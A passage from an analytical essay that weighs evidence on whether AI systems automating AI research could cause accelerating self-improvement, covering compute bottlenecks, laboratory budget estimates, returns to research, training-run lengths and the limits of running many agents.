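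A third experiment would have a leading model create data for its own next version, without help from a stronger model or human experts. If this worked over several rounds, on problems beyond the level of the best human examples, it would be strong evidence that AI can do without human data. Measuring the time and compute needed for each round would also show whether the handicap stays fixed or grows.

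## Would limited compute and long training runs hold self-improvement back?

AI systems doing AI research would have to test their ideas by training models, so a million of them might spend much of their time waiting for the same chips. How much this would slow them down depends on how far better thinking can replace experiments, which nobody has measured reliably. The first estimates for AI research come from the budgets of four laboratories, and they support both the view that limited compute would hold self-improvement back and the view that it wouldn't. Training each new model also takes months, which would limit the pace even if there were plenty of chips for experiments.

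### How a shortage of chips could cap the pace

Tom Davidson sets out the objection in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) before arguing against it. Machine learning is an experimental field, and researchers often can't tell whether an idea works until they have trained a model with it. AIs doing research could waste less compute than people do, but once their experiments were as efficient as possible, adding more of them would achieve little. Ideas would also get harder to find, so each improvement would take more experiments, and progress on a fixed stock of chips would slow.

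Economists describe this kind of limit with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution. If *L* is research labour, including AI researchers, and *E* is experiment compute, then research effort is

*R* = (*a* × *L*<sup>*ρ*</sup> + (1 − *a*) × *E*<sup>*ρ*</sup>)<sup>1/*ρ*</sup>.

The weight *a*, between 0 and 1, describes how much labour matters compared with experiments. The exponent *ρ* (rho) describes how easily either can replace the other, and the elasticity of substitution is *σ* = 1/(1 − *ρ*).

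Suppose that *L* and *E* are both 1 today, so *R* is also 1. If *ρ* is negative, *L*<sup>*ρ*</sup> shrinks towards zero as *L* grows. The labour term then disappears, and *R* can never exceed

(1 − *a*)<sup>1/*ρ*</sup> × *E*.

With *a* = 0.5 and *ρ* = −1, this ceiling is 2, so even an unlimited number of AI researchers could at most double the pace. With *ρ* = −0.2, the ceiling is 32. There is no ceiling if *ρ* is 0 or more. The table shows how much faster research would go with more labour and the same chips, when *a* is 0.5.

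| *ρ* | *σ* | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times | 100,000 times | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.5 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 20 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 3.0 | 18 | 66 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 316 | No limit |

A ceiling on research effort would also stop progress from accelerating. Once effort can't rise, each doubling of efficiency takes 2<sup>*β*</sup> times as long as the last, just as it does with a human staff of fixed size. Suppose the ceiling is six times today's effort, and *λ* and *β* are both 1. Progress could at first be six times as fast as today, but it would be back to today's pace once AI software was six times as efficient. With a ceiling of 32 times today's effort, that would happen once software was 32 times as efficient.

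Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, show that when *σ* is below 1, software progress can keep accelerating only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. If ideas did get easier to find this way, a fixed number of human researchers could have produced an intelligence explosion by themselves, which they consider fairly implausible.

The ceiling also depends heavily on *a*, the weight on labour. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, guess that compute takes about two-thirds of the money leading laboratories spend on research. If laboratories divide their money sensibly, *a* is then about a third, and the ceiling for *ρ* = −0.2 is 7.6 instead of 32. At *ρ* = 0 there is no ceiling, but doubling the number of AI researchers would still add only 26% to research effort. This low weight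 on labour cuts the returns to research to a third of their value, which puts all of Ho and Whitfill's estimates below the threshold for acceleration.

The ceiling would rise in proportion to experiment compute, so the objection is strongest against a software intelligence explosion, where the number of chips doesn't grow.

Davidson reports that economists' estimates of *ρ* for other industries range from about −1.2 to −0.15, which implies ceilings between roughly 2 and 100. In a post that Davidson quotes, Epoch AI chose an estimate for American manufacturing that implies a ceiling of about 6. But factories and AI laboratories use labour and machines very differently, so data from AI laboratories would be better evidence.

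### What four laboratories' budgets show

Whitfill and Wu collected such data for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese developer DeepSeek, with 27 observations that each cover one company in one year between 2014 and 2024. None of these companies had varied labour and compute in a controlled way, so Whitfill and Wu looked at how the companies responded to prices. If compute becomes 1% cheaper relative to wages, a company that wants to keep its costs down will use about *σ*% more compute per employee.

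Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over the period, and research compute per employee rose even faster than the price fell. The baseline estimate of *σ* is 2.58, so halving the relative price of compute leads a laboratory to use about six times as much per employee. If that is right, labour and compute are strong substitutes, and a shortage of chips wouldn't cap the pace of research.

The baseline assumes that researchers need a certain number of calculations. But they may need experiments close in size to the largest models, and those models kept growing. So Whitfill and Wu also measured compute by the number of near-frontier experiments it could support, dividing research compute by training compute. The price of one such experiment rose faster than wages, because the experiments grew faster than calculations got cheaper. Laboratories still spent a growing share of their research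 money on experiments. If staff and experiments were good substitutes, laboratories would have shifted spending toward staff instead.

This version gives a *σ* of −0.10. Negative values are impossible in the model, but the result is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, more labour is useless without more experiments, and vice versa.

The same price and staffing data lead to opposite conclusions, depending on whether research needs calculations or near-frontier experiments. Whitfill and Wu don't choose between these assumptions. The baseline relies on better data, but if it were correct, accounting for training compute shouldn't change the estimate. Instead, the estimate changes completely.

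The second estimate has a more serious weakness, which is that Whitfill and Wu had only one figure for research compute, a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on it as on training in 2024. They applied this ratio to every company and year. The number of near-frontier experiments therefore never changes in their data, although the estimate is supposed to show how laboratories adjust it. They warn that the result "could be badly wrong" if the true ratio changed a lot. The assumption also puts nearly the same numbers on both sides of the equation, which probably explains why the equation fits the data almost perfectly.

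The data are also rough because the headcounts include staff who do no research and many of the wages come from job advertisements and salary websites. Using only the years from 2020 lowers the baseline *σ* to 1.49, and calculating the price of compute differently lowers it to 0.89. A value slightly below 1 would imply a ceiling, though a high one of about 300 if *a* is 0.5. The second version gives values close to or below zero in every check.

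In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, called these findings inconclusive. They want AI companies to give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experiment compute, then compare the teams' progress. Since that would be expensive, they suggest using AI labour instead of people. The cheapest option would be to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute or both. Ho and Whitfill proposed a similar experiment with random compute budgets in 2025.

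Until someone runs such an experiment, forecasts have to assume the answer or leave it out. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) assumes that better algorithms come only from experiment compute. In its model, halving the growth of compute halves the growth in the length of tasks AI can complete, and adding human researchers reduces that loss only from 50% to about 45%. The model in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) leaves a full account of compute's role to future research.

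### Could AI researchers get more from the same chips?

Davidson doubts that estimates from factories apply to AI research. They usually come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied by about a factor of two, while a software intelligence explosion might increase research labour a thousandfold or more. They also measure what happens when a company hires more workers of the same kind, but AI researchers could become faster and more skilled as well as more numerous.

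Most of the estimates also cover short periods, and longer studies tend to find that labour can replace capital more easily. The economist Charles Jones has suggested that companies need time to invent production methods that suit a new mix of workers and machines. Davidson thinks AI researchers might reorganise their work in days or weeks. But they would have to find out which new methods work, and that could require experiments.

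These are good reasons to distrust the low ceilings, but they don't show that the true ceiling is high. The true ceiling depends on how AI researchers could save compute. Davidson mainly suggests running smaller experiments, choosing them better and making the code more efficient.

Smaller experiments would help most. When algorithmic efficiency doubles, the same chips can train twice as many models of a given ability. By raising efficiency, self-improving AI would increase the number of experiments as well as the number of researchers.

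This only works if a useful experiment needs a certain level of ability. If it needs a certain share of the compute in the largest training run, better algorithms don't help, because they improve the experiments and the largest run by the same factor, as Whitfill and Wu point out. AI researchers would then have to get better at predicting the results of large runs from small ones. If they could learn as much from runs with a thousandth of the full compute as they now learn from runs with a hundredth, they could do ten times as many experiments.

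Davidson argues that near-frontier experiments can't be essential. The largest training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the world can run fewer near-frontier experiments now than ten years ago, yet algorithmic progress hasn't slowed. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, Josephson (2025) replies that small experiments have grown too. A test on a few hundred H100 chips is small next to a frontier run but very large by the standards of a few years ago. Both points are correct. Experiments have shrunk relative to the largest run but grown in absolute size, so past progress doesn't show how research would go if they stopped growing.

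There is some evidence that small training runs can predict the results of large ones. A commenter on Josephson's essay notes that OpenAI predicted GPT-4's performance from runs with a thousandth of the compute. But predicting how a known method will perform at a larger scale is easier than finding out which of a hundred new methods will still work at that scale.

Choosing experiments better can save only so much compute. Suppose a team runs 100 equally large experiments and five of them lead to an improvement. AI researchers who always picked those five would make the same progress with a twentieth of the compute. Better choices couldn't reduce it further, because the five successful ideas would still need testing.

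It is hard to say how close AI could get to this. Davidson cites a survey in which eight AI researchers estimated how much faster progress would be if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one instead of its median one. The median answer was six times. That suggests skill matters a great deal, but the estimates are guesses from a small group. AI's judgement is also still uneven. In Anthropic's test of research choices, Claude's suggestions rarely beat those of researchers who had chosen well.

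Avoiding mistakes would save less compute than avoiding bad ideas, at least if the French speech model Moshi is typical. Debugging and failed runs took almost 14% of the compute used for Moshi's new parts. Without them, the same chips could have done about 1.16 times as much useful work.

Speedups from more efficient code have the clearest limit. Cunningham and colleagues note that a program already running at 50% of a chip's maximum speed can become at most twice as fast. Large training runs typically reach 15% to 40% of the maximum, so perfect code would make them about 2.5 to 7 times as fast.

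If better choices saved a factor of 20 and better code a factor of 3, the same chips would support 60 times as much progress. With *a* = 0.5, a ceiling of 60 corresponds to a *ρ* of about −0.17. The factor of 20 comes from a made-up example, but this *ρ* is within the range of −0.2 to 0 that Davidson considers most likely.

Davidson says the exact value within this range makes little difference until research labour has grown about 100,000-fold. The table suggests it matters earlier, because with 1,000 times as much labour, research would be 32 times as fast if *ρ* is 0 but only 10 times as fast if *ρ* is −0.2. Davidson's broader conclusion still holds, since even a tenfold speed-up would be dramatic. Research could probably still accelerate a lot at first despite a shortage of chips, though the shortage could well end the acceleration later.

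AI researchers might also make progress in ways that need fewer large experiments, such as building better tools around a finished model or collecting better data. Davidson argues that only one of these approaches has to work. If some kinds of research need little compute, AI researchers can concentrate on those. This is plausible for a while, but each approach may have its own limit, and switching between them doesn't help once the ones that need little compute are exhausted.

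AIs that do research would also need chips to run on, so compute would matter more after automation. The commenter on Josephson's essay guesses that cutting a laboratory's compute to a fifth would slow algorithmic progress by a factor of about 2 with today's human researchers, and by about 3.5 if AI did all the research, because the cut would then reduce the number of researchers as well as the number of experiments.

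The two sides' forecasts are closer than their arguments suggest. After allowing for compute bottlenecks, Davidson estimates a 10% to 40% chance that software alone could increase effective compute 100,000-fold within a year. Epoch AI's essay on software progress predicts strong bottlenecks, but still gives about a 15% chance of similarly fast progress. METR's finding that compute was unlikely to stop progress at Anthropic within a year doesn't support either side, because Anthropic's supply of chips is growing quickly.

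### Improvements that only pay off at large scale

Compute may also affect software progress through the size of training runs, regardless of how many experiments researchers can run. Some new methods save a larger share of compute in larger runs. Suppose a method is twice as efficient as the old one in a small run, and this gain doubles whenever compute rises tenfold. A developer whose runs grow a millionfold will see the gain rise from 2 to 128 without inventing anything else, but the gain will stop rising if the runs stop growing.

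Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found that much of the past progress in training language models was of this kind. To explain an earlier estimate that algorithms became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023, they trained small models with and without the best-known innovations of that period. Most innovations made training less than twice as efficient. All of them together made it 7.9 times as efficient, less than the 21.7 times that multiplying the separate gains would give.

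They then measured how the transformer's advantage over the older LSTM grows with compute. By extending this trend to the compute developers used in 2023, they estimate that switching from the LSTM to an early transformer reduced the compute needed by a factor of 352.

The other gain that grew with scale came from dividing training compute better between model size and data. Until 2022, many developers followed a rule from OpenAI researchers that favoured larger models. DeepMind's Chinchilla study then showed that model size and data should grow at the same rate. The older rule wasted little compute in small runs but increasingly more in larger ones. Correcting it cut the compute needed by a factor of 3.7 at the scale of 2023 training runs.

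Together, these two changes account for a factor of about 1,300 out of the 3,360 that Gundlach and colleagues could explain. The other innovations contributed a combined factor of only 2.6. For a developer limited to small runs of 10<sup>16</sup> operations, algorithms might have become only 20 times as efficient over the whole period, which is less than the improvement in chips.

Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* estimates how much algorithmic efficiency would have improved if compute had stayed fixed. Using somewhat different figures from the same research, it compares a 21,400-fold gain between 2017 and 2025 with a 155-fold gain for training runs that stayed at 10<sup>18</sup> operations. Efficiency would have doubled about every 13 months instead of every seven. Nearly all of the 155-fold gain comes from the transformer, so progress after that invention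 would have been much slower.

The case for a software intelligence explosion is weaker if much of past progress came from growing training runs, because research then contributed less than forecasters assumed when they estimated its returns. Epoch AI thinks existing estimates may be far too high for this reason, although the rapid progress of recent years is a reason to raise them.

Gundlach and colleagues' figures are uncertain. Their transformers had at most 29 million parameters, and they extrapolated the results to training runs more than 10,000 times as large. They also estimated the effect of mixture-of-experts designs, which use only some of a model's parameters for each token, from the scientific literature rather than experiments. They assumed that these designs halve the compute needed at any scale. Forethought cites studies that found 7-fold and 20-fold savings in large runs,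 so progress may have depended on scale even more than Gundlach and colleagues calculated.

The research doesn't cover better data or post-training, which probably account for much of recent progress. Improvements in data may depend less on scale. Epoch AI suggests that AI researchers might make rapid progress just by building better RL environments. But reinforcement learning seems to need a model that can already succeed sometimes.

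Methods that work well at large scale may also be hard to discover without large experiments. Gundlach and colleagues warn that such a method may look unremarkable in a small test, or even make the model worse. In that case, limited compute would prevent researchers from finding good methods as well as from benefiting from them.

Josephson reached a similar conclusion from a review of published research and experiments on a small version of GPT-2. Three innovations that help at any scale made training about 3.5 times as efficient, compared with 10 to 50 times or more for the best methods at large scale. But multi-query attention was the only innovation his team tested that it thought needed large scale. It saves memory when a finished model runs, so a test of training efficiency couldn't show its main benefit.

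The commenter on Josephson's essay also points out that researchers first developed the transformer, mixture-of-experts designs and multi-query attention in experiments of about 10<sup>19</sup> operations or fewer. Today's largest runs use roughly ten million times as many. So a method that is most useful at large scale can still show a benefit in a small test. The transformer, for instance, already had a clear advantage in Gundlach and colleagues' smallest runs. However, a list of methods developed in small experiments would leave out any idea that shows no benefit at that scale.

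One reply to Gundlach and colleagues is that researchers looked for methods that improve with scale because compute was growing. A developer that expects its next training run to be ten times as large has good reason to prefer such a method to one that saves the same share of compute at every scale. If compute stopped growing, researchers would look for other improvements, and there might be more of these than past progress suggests.

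DeepSeek's experience gives this some support. American export controls limited its access to advanced chips, so its engineers worked hard to save compute. The final training run of DeepSeek-V3 took 2.8 million chip-hours, while Meta's Llama 3.1 took 30.8 million, on faster chips. Yet the shortage didn't lead DeepSeek's engineers to a different kind of progress. Josephson notes that their most valuable innovations work best at large scale.

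Anyone who makes this reply also has to explain why developers wouldn't already have found these improvements, since a method that halves the cost of every run is worth a lot of money even when compute is growing. Epoch AI suspects that large improvements of this kind are rare, but adds that AI systems much more capable than human researchers might still find them.

Forethought offers a stronger reason for optimism about progress with a fixed number of chips. Each increase in training compute makes new methods worthwhile, and researchers need time to explore them. If the number of chips stopped growing tomorrow, researchers would still have the largest training runs ever to work with and many untested methods that only work at that scale. This backlog of methods could support rapid progress for a while, though it would shrink as researchers worked through it.

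### How long each generation takes

AI systems that do research can't benefit from a more capable successor until it is trained. Forethought treats this as a separate obstacle from the shortage of compute for experiments. If the largest training runs keep taking about seven months, a developer can finish fewer than two generations a year, however many good ideas it has. The AI systems would keep finding improvements during a run, but most of these would have to wait for the next model, and the systems would not become more capable in the meantime.

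Starting runs more often doesn't solve this if the number of chips is fixed. A developer could start a new six-month run every month by giving each one a sixth of its chips, but each model would then get only a sixth of the compute. To shorten runs without making the models less capable, the developer has to use some of its gains in algorithmic efficiency.

Suppose each model is trained with algorithms four times as efficient as those used for the previous one. The developer can keep every run at six months and use the whole gain to make the model more capable, or it can make each run half as long as the last and still double effective compute each time.

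| Model | Algorithmic efficiency | Six-month runs: finished after | Effective compute | Halved runs: finished after | Effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 6 months | 1 | 6 months | 1 |
| Second | 4 | 12 months | 4 | 9 months | 2 |
| Third | 16 | 18 months | 16 | 10.5 months | 4 |
| Fourth | 64 | 24 months | 64 | 11.3 months | 8 |
| Fifth | 256 | 30 months | 256 | 11.6 months | 16 |

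After a year, the developer with shorter runs has a model with 16 times the effective compute of its first one, while the other developer's model has only 4 times that of its first. Long runs therefore don't rule out acceleration, because faster software progress makes it both possible and worthwhile for developers to shorten them.

But the example assumes that AI researchers can find each fourfold improvement in half the time the last one took. The fifth run lasts only 11 days, so they would have about 11 days to find the improvement for the sixth model. Experiments take time too, and some depend on the results of earlier ones. If an improvement takes five three-day experiments that must be run in sequence, it will take at least 15 days, however many AI researchers work on it. Ho and Whitfill point out that the usual equation for software progress leaves out this limit. With enough researchers,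 the equation would allow unlimited progress in five minutes.

AI researchers could shorten these sequences by running smaller experiments or by spreading each one over more chips. If the number of chips is fixed, giving more to one experiment leaves fewer for the others, so a developer in a hurry would learn less from each week of computing.

Developers can also improve a model without repeating its pretraining. Post-training took about 9 days of Olmo's 56-day schedule, so a team that repeated only the post-training could produce a new version about six times as often. Epoch AI lists an estimate that a single post-training technique has often improved a model as much as using 5 to 30 times more training compute would. On some benchmarks, early reasoning models gained about as much as they would have from a tenfold increase in pretraining compute.

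Some improvements require no training. Better tools can help an existing model complete longer tasks, and more efficient code for running it can let the developer run more AI researchers the same day. But such improvements can also use more compute. Reasoning models write much longer answers, so each AI researcher would take up more of the chips that experiments need.

A new design usually requires pretraining a new model, so improving existing models can't deliver every kind of progress. The transformer gave the largest gain that Gundlach and colleagues measured, and nobody could have added it to a finished LSTM by post-training. AI researchers could therefore make frequent small improvements between long training runs, but they would have to wait for the next run to make the largest advances in design.

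## Would self-improvement keep accelerating or lose strength?

Nobody can tell yet, because estimates differ on whether the feedback from better AI to faster AI research is strong enough to sustain acceleration without more staff or chips. One rough calculation puts it at a little over half the required strength in mid-2026. The feedback is probably getting stronger, and a change in one uncertain number in the calculation would reverse the result. People could also slow the process by testing models, deciding who gets chips, or refusing to let development go faster.

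### Estimates of the returns to research

If AI did all the research on a fixed number of chips, progress would keep accelerating only if the returns to research, *r*, were greater than 1. When progress is steady, *r* equals the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. If both triple every year, *r* is 1. If efficiency grows tenfold a year while effort triples, *r* is ln 10 / ln 3, or about 2.1.

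Estimates of efficiency growth cover roughly that range. Cunningham and colleagues list a threefold yearly gain for pretraining alone, a 3.5-fold gain for the whole training process, and Epoch AI's tenfold gain. Karthik Tadepalli of the Centre for the Governance of AI combines several sources in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. One is the price of running open models that reach a fixed score on difficult science questions, which falls 3.2-fold a year (90% interval 1.5 to 6.8) after allowing for cheaper hardware. Another, by Gundlach and colleagues, implies a gain of only about 9% a year from improvements that help equally at every scale.

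Research effort is also hard to measure. Staff numbers at leading laboratories have grown about 2.4-fold a year, but effort also includes experiments and, increasingly, work by AI.

Researchers have therefore looked for evidence in several fields. Erdil and colleagues (2024) used the history of computer chess. Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), started from computer vision and adjusted the result.

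| Estimate | Evidence | Central value of *r* | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues, 2024 | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Forethought (Eth and Davidson), 2025 | Several kinds of software | None given | 1 to 4 |
| Ho and Whitfill, 2025 | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill, 2025 | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Davidson and Houlden, 2025 | Computer vision, with adjustments | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
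| Tadepalli, 2026 | Prices of running models, and training efficiency | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

Most of the central values are above 1, but most of the ranges extend below 1. The highest central value, 1.89, falls to 0.63 if labour has a weight of only a third in research, as Ho and Whitfill guess.

Davidson and Houlden use a lot of judgement to reach their figure of 1.2. They start from computer vision, where training efficiency doubled about 1.4 times for each doubling of research effort. They double this to 2.8 because more efficient training also produces more capable AI researchers, and raise it to 4 to include post-training. They then lower it to 3 because the supply of chips for experiments would stop growing, and to 1.7 because researchers would no longer get ever larger computers for discovering new methods. Finally, they lower it to 1.2 because they expect the returns to get worse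 before AI takes over the research.

These corrections nearly cancel out, but applying only the upward ones would give 4, and applying only the downward ones about 0.4. Historical data can't show which is right, because no field has ever had a rapidly growing number of researchers and a fixed number of chips.

### A year after full automation

Davidson and Houlden also simulate how much progress would follow. They imagine an AI company that can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. They use surveys of researchers and a simple economic model to estimate that software progress would then be 2 to 32 times as fast as in 2020–2024, with a median of 8. The simulation draws this speed-up and *r* at random from their ranges, along with how far software can improve before reaching its limits. The number of chips stays fixed, and *r* falls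 as software approaches those limits.

| Progress at the recent pace | Chance that it takes a year or less | Chance that it takes four months or less |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years' worth | About 60% | About 40% |
| At least 10 years' worth | About 20% | About 10% |

Davidson and Houlden assume that half of recent progress came from more computing power, so software alone would take six years at its old pace to produce three years of overall progress. At eight times that pace, it would take nine months, even without further acceleration. The first row of the table therefore depends mostly on the initial jump in pace. Ten years of overall progress would take two and a half years at the faster pace, so the second row depends much more on whether progress keeps accelerating.

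These probabilities assume that full automation happens. The simulation leaves out any pauses for people to understand new systems, check their safety or assess legal risks. Davidson and Houlden have little confidence in the exact numbers.

One weakness is that less capable AI would probably find the easiest improvements before full automation, leaving fewer for later. A version of the simulation with gradual automation still gave broadly the same result. Forecasters who weren't asked to assume full automation were more cautious about the coming years. In a METR study from August 2025, experts gave a median 20% chance that effective compute would grow three times as fast by 2029, and forecasters with strong track records gave 8%. Both groups made their forecasts before the acceleration at Anthropic.

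### Cheaper researchers and more capable ones

The usual equation for software progress treats many weak researchers as a substitute for one excellent researcher. Tadepalli objects that no number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. His model therefore separates efficiency from capability. Efficiency is how much research AI can do with a given amount of computing on tasks it can already do, and capability is the share of research tasks it can do at all.

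To keep accelerating, self-improvement needs gains in both efficiency and capability. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still require people limit the overall speedup, as in Amdahl's law. If only capability improves, the same chips have to cover more tasks, and they can't run any more AI researchers than before.

Each therefore has its own returns to research, and both have to exceed 1. Tadepalli's central estimates are 1.07 for efficiency and 3.45 for capability. When he drew the uncertain inputs at random 200,000 times, both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of the draws. He warns that this is not the probability of a software intelligence explosion, because the input ranges reflect only the spread of published evidence. Efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of the draws. Both returns exceeded 1 in none of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress, and in 85% of the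 fifth with the fastest.

The capability estimate may be too high. Tadepalli bases it on METR's benchmark, where the length of software tasks that AI can complete with a 50% success rate has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. He calculates from the lengths of the benchmark's tasks that each doubling automates about 60% of the work that people still do. This assumes that a task's length determines whether AI can do it, but choosing a research question may take only an hour and still be beyond an AI that can complete days-long software tasks.

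Data from OpenAI also suggest slower progress on real research. Naam finds that the length of task OpenAI's agents completed 80% of the time was much the same in July 2026 as over the first seven months of the year. Had it followed the benchmark trend, it would have roughly tripled in seven months. Researchers may have assigned harder tasks as the agents improved, which would hide some progress. But if true growth was much slower than on the benchmark, capability could be the bottleneck after all.

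### Is today's feedback strong enough?

Cunningham and colleagues estimate how strong the feedback is now, while people still direct most of the research. They use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Across existing models, the index rises by 6.5 points for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of training compute. Doubling compute therefore adds 6.5 × ln 2, or about 4.5 points. They assume doubling algorithmic efficiency adds the same.

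They take *r* to be 1, because efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. Research effort must then double for the next doubling of efficiency to take as long as the last. Self-improvement can therefore keep accelerating if a gain of 4.5 points on the index more than doubles research effort, which means raising it by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%, per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research at least 15% more productive.

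The actual gain seems to have been smaller. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies hadn't clearly shown that AI made programmers more productive at all. Anthropic's staff later estimated a fourfold uplift. Spread evenly over the 16 points, that is

ln 4 / 16 ≈ 0.087,

or about 9% per point.

Even this is probably too high, because Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is an overestimate. The standard economic model that METR applied to Anthropic's code output gives an uplift of about 2.8, or 6.5% per point. Labour is also only one input to research. If experiments matter as much as labour, 6.5% more labour adds only about 3.2% to research effort, roughly a fifth of what the condition requires.

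That is close to the estimate of the futurist Ramez Naam, who thinks the feedback would have to be 5 to 10 times as strong as it is now to sustain itself. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam calls the calculation tentative and notes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI. He still expects progress to be very fast by the standards of other technologies.

The result could also be wrong in the other direction. If efficiency grows tenfold a year, as Epoch AI guesses, *r* is 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7% per point, below the 9% estimate. The estimate and the threshold are equal when efficiency grows about sevenfold a year. But tenfold growth fits poorly with the rest of the calculation. Together with fivefold growth in training compute, it should have added about 25 points to the index each year, while Anthropic's models gained 15.5 a year before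 late 2025. With threefold growth, the expected gain is about 18 points a year.

METR, where Cunningham works, called the calibration "very loose" in a July note on the research (METR, 2026). It found no overwhelming evidence for any of the bottlenecks and couldn't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

Cunningham and colleagues expect the gain per point to rise. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. One reason is that automating the same amount of work helps more when people have less left to do. If AI does its share of a researcher's tasks instantly, raising that share from zero to 25% makes the researcher 1.33 times as productive, while raising it from 50% to 75% doubles productivity. The gain per point from the latest models may therefore be much larger than the average over 16 points.

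### Why a faster pace isn't enough

Acceleration is self-sustaining only if it would continue with a fixed number of people and chips. METR estimates that Anthropic's progress has doubled, but Anthropic has been adding both people and chips, so the estimate doesn't show that self-improvement is already sustaining itself.

Feedback that is too weak to sustain itself can still make progress much faster. Suppose new staff and chips raise algorithmic efficiency by 1%. At 9% per point, the better AI then adds 0.56% to research effort, which raises efficiency by another 0.56%. The next gain is 0.32%, and so on, for a total of about 2.3%. Progress would eventually be more than twice as fast as without the feedback, but it would slow down if the company stopped adding staff and chips. The pace of progress could therefore double whether or not the feedback can sustain itself.

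METR ruled out growth in training compute as the cause of Anthropic's acceleration, but Dean Ball points out in *Iron Makes Iron* (2026) that companies have also greatly increased the inference compute that runs their AI researchers. Ball works at OpenAI but was giving his own views. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for running coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. An increase like that can't happen many more times, because the share can't exceed 100%.

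Ball calls it weak recursion when a technology helps produce a better version of itself, as iron tools helped people make more iron. Strong recursion would mean that AI planned and built its own successor. He sees plenty of evidence of weak recursion in the companies' data and almost none of strong recursion. But the distinction is about who directs the work, so it doesn't settle whether progress will accelerate. Ball acknowledges that weak recursion could also produce very fast progress.

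Income from better models could make up for weak software feedback. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, the strengths of the feedback loops add up, and progress can sustain itself if the total exceeds 1. The software loop has a strength of 0.56 at 9% per point, so spending AI revenue on chips and data would have to contribute more than 0.44. This acceleration would be slower because it would depend on building factories and data centres.

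### Lossy self-improvement

Nathan Lambert, who helped develop the open post-training method Tülu 3, expects AI to do much of the work of building AI without causing an intelligence explosion. In *Lossy self-improvement* (2026), he argues that friction weakens each round of self-improvement, so progress will be closer to linear than exponential.

Lambert's first reason is that agents are good at improving a single number, such as the error on a test set, while the best researchers make many ideas work together. He says more than 90% of the difficulty of post-training is gaining the last 1% to 3% of performance without making the model worse at other things. When he was a doctoral student, many people had high hopes for AutoML, software that searched automatically for better model designs, but it never changed how he worked.

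Cunningham and colleagues also consider it plausible that AI gets rapidly better at measurable research tasks but not at making major breakthroughs. Algorithmic efficiency could then accelerate without a similar acceleration in AI's usefulness elsewhere. They add that a narrow system might still discover something of broad value, such as a way for models to learn from much less data.

In a comment on Lambert's earlier essay, *State of play of AI progress* (2025), a reader who expects an intelligence explosion agrees that automating programming wouldn't be enough, and expects it to make research only about three times as fast. The large speed-ups in *AI 2027*, the forecast Lambert was criticising, come later, from AI that is better than people at all of AI research, including the messy parts. Lambert's objection is then a reason to expect AI to take longer to reach that stage, if it can reach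 it at all.

METR's findings don't show which is right, because they cover well-specified tasks, where Lambert also expects rapid improvement. But it is hard to predict which kinds of research will be difficult to automate. Hindustan Times' *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?* points out that designing new algorithms seemed relatively safe from automation until Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve began doing it.

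### Does running more agents help?

Lambert also doubts that companies can make good use of thousands of agents. A researcher gains a lot from directing three or four. Some people can keep 30 or 40 busy, but few could think of 300 or 400 useful tasks every day. He expects AI managers to have the same problem, because similar agents tend to come up with similar solutions.

Data from OpenAI seem to support this. According to Naam, the company's token use per researcher rose 124-fold, while experiments per researcher rose only 1.6-fold. If experiments grow as a power of tokens, the exponent is about 0.1, so doubling the number of experiments would take roughly a thousand times as many tokens. In the tests with larger teams of agents that Naam reviewed, each tenfold increase in the number of agents added at most a fixed amount of ability. Returns that weak couldn't keep self-improvement going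 if each doubling of efficiency takes a fixed percentage more research than the last.

The number of experiments is a poor measure of what the agents contributed, though. Experiments need chips, so their number may have risen slowly because chips were scarce. The agents may also have used the extra tokens to design better experiments or check the results.

Large teams of agents have also solved very hard problems. OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics, by running about 10,000 agents for 88 hours. Naam replies that the number of agents doesn't show how much the additional ones contributed. Measuring that would require giving the same problem to teams of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 agents.

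Naam's argument is strongest against the idea that huge numbers of today's models could cause an intelligence explosion. Self-improvement would also make each agent more capable, and tests that only add copies of the same model can't measure the effect of that.

### When the easy gains run out

AI might instead make the easy improvements quickly and then get stuck. Tom Cunningham and Manish Shetty (2026) compare AI research to picking apples, where an AI can pick every apple up to a certain height. Their model assumes that AI labour is abundant, as Tadepalli explains, so the apples within reach are soon gone. Running more copies then achieves nothing until a more capable AI can reach higher.

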